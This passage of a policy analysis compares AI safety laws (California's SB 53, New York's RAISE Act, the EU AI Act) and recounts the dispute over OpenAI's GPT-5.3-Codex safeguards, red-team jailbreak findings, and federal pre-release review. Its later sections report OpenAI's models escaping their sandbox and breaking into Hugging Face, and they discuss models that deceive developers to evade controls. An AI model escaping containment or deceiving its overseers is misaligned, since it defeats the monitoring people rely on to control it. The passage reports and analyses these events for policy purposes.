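The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets more information than the public. By the time a model launches, the office receives a report with the test results and the reasons for release. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, after an interim version. The company has to publish only summaries, and only if they help to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore be telling the AI Office much more than the reviewers of the AI Safety Index could find.

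The New York legislature modeled much of its RAISE Act on SB 53. The act uses the same revenue threshold, and lawmakers cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the amounts in the table, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

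| | SB 53 | European AI Act and code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
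| Enforced by | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general and the new office |

The Commission's powers are therefore in force in December 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. European lawmakers delayed other parts of the AI Act in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

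Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. A company with that much annual revenue could face a European fine of about $2 billion, 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. But neither law requires a developer to get permission before launching a model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

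OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for several protections at the High level, including safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model widely in its own work. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

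OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cybersecurity ability needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, that internal experts had confirmed the finding, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

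Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch.

OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but wrote in its system card that the monitoring ran too late to prevent harm and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the broader reading of the rule is correct, this account supports much of the allegation.

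OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It did not apply the same caution to long-range autonomy, even though it conceded that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. If it had been as cautious there, the safeguards might have been necessary even under OpenAI's own narrower reading.

In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week after Nolan's report, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). California has announced no penalty over this release, so no court has decided which reading is right. Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for a developer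 that fails to follow its framework.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, also reported a dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical level. Johnston thought they had, but the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and he saw that OpenAI could argue the models fell short because the flaws they used might not have included the most severe kind.

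### Why vague promises are safer

Suppose two developers use the same classifier, which stops 96 of every 100 attacks. One promised in its framework to stop at least 98, while the other promised "appropriate" protection. The first has broken SB 53 and may owe a penalty of up to $1 million, but the second has probably complied, although the public faces the same danger from both. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to remove the number, which the law allows if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

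OpenAI's decision on misuse shows how much discretion an undefined standard leaves a developer. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the model that screens for dangerous requests and found six universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, partly because such jailbreaks were hard to find and it could detect people who used them. That judgment may have been reasonable, but if it wasn't, the attorney general would struggle to prove it. The Midas Project based its complaint on the misalignment rule, which came closer to a yes-or-no requirement.

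Developers have some reasons to make specific promises. The European code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, and a developer with an empty framework would look careless to customers and reviewers. But SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject, and sets no minimum for the safeguards. Johnston told Nolan that violating the law would be "especially embarrassing" because it requires so little.

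Anthropic protected its Responsible Scaling Policy from this legal risk by writing a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework in December 2025 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the current voluntary policy leaves out.

The voluntary policy still contains some of Anthropic's most demanding promises, including outside reviews of its risk reports and delays when rivals are careful. If Anthropic broke one of these, California could not fine it for that alone unless the promise also appeared in the compliance framework. The state could still act if the company misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Separating the documents lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal liability, but readers have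 to check which document contains a promise before treating it as enforceable.

### An incident outside the reporting rules

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The station reports that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

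The exclusion appears only in a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it applies only to tests designed to produce that behavior. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and nobody had told them to escape. The state could therefore have argued that the clause applied, but would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

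The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if nobody is hurt. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It is less clear whether the code applies to the other, which OpenAI had not released.

California responded through older laws. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

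The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the state wins, a judge could order the company to change how it tests models, which a fine under SB 53 would not do. But because the case rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances, it may give other developers another reason to make theirs less specific.

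### What the federal government does before a release

The federal government tests some models before launch, but only if their developers agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews in May 2026. CAISI had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

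President Trump expanded this voluntary system by executive order on June 2, 2026. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials had until August 1 to design a framework that would let developers give the government access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

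An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

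Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license but doesn't create a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

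The department later gave specific trusted partners access and ended the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026)). The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) analyzed it, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description. Other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar order or how to avoid one.

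In December 2025, Trump also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but Congress could override it with a stricter or weaker federal standard.

### Whether vetting before launch should be compulsory

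Under compulsory vetting, a developer could not release a model until a public body had approved it. Supporters can point to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the researcher Steven Adler's view that developers should not evaluate themselves, and adds that developers also write the standards.

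Another reason is that a fine comes after the harm, and even a recall order can't retrieve published weights. Every competitor would also have to wait, as with compulsory audits.

Anthropic supports a version of this idea. After the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The export controls strengthen the argument because they show that officials may stop a model even without a vetting law. A law could at least require officials to publish the standard, meet a deadline and allow an appeal.

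The most obvious objection to a review before release is delay. Anthropic's main launches from April to November came 63 to 84 days apart, so a 90-day review of one model would have continued past the date the next was ready. A 30-day review would have taken up between a third and a half of each interval. During a review, foreign developers could keep releasing models in their own markets, and defenders would wait longer for tools that find software flaws. A regulator could ease these problems by reviewing models during development, or by letting vetted defenders use them first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

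Political abuse is harder to prevent. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a district court found that the government had retaliated against the company. An agency with the power to approve models could punish a company more quietly, by finding fault with its tests. Independent reviewers, published reasons for the agency's decisions and quick access to a court would reduce the danger, but all three would be harder to provide when evidence about cyberattacks is secret.

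Approval might also give false reassurance. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A regulator would also face the technical problems that developers already have, such as tests that have become too easy for the models and jailbreaks that appear only after release.

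A review at launch would not have covered the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. To address such dangers, a regulator would have to check the test environment and the monitoring before the developer ran the model. That would require access to the company's internal systems and could delay research as well as sales. Vetting at launch is better suited to the danger of misuse by customers, because reviewers could attack the finished safeguards before criminals could.
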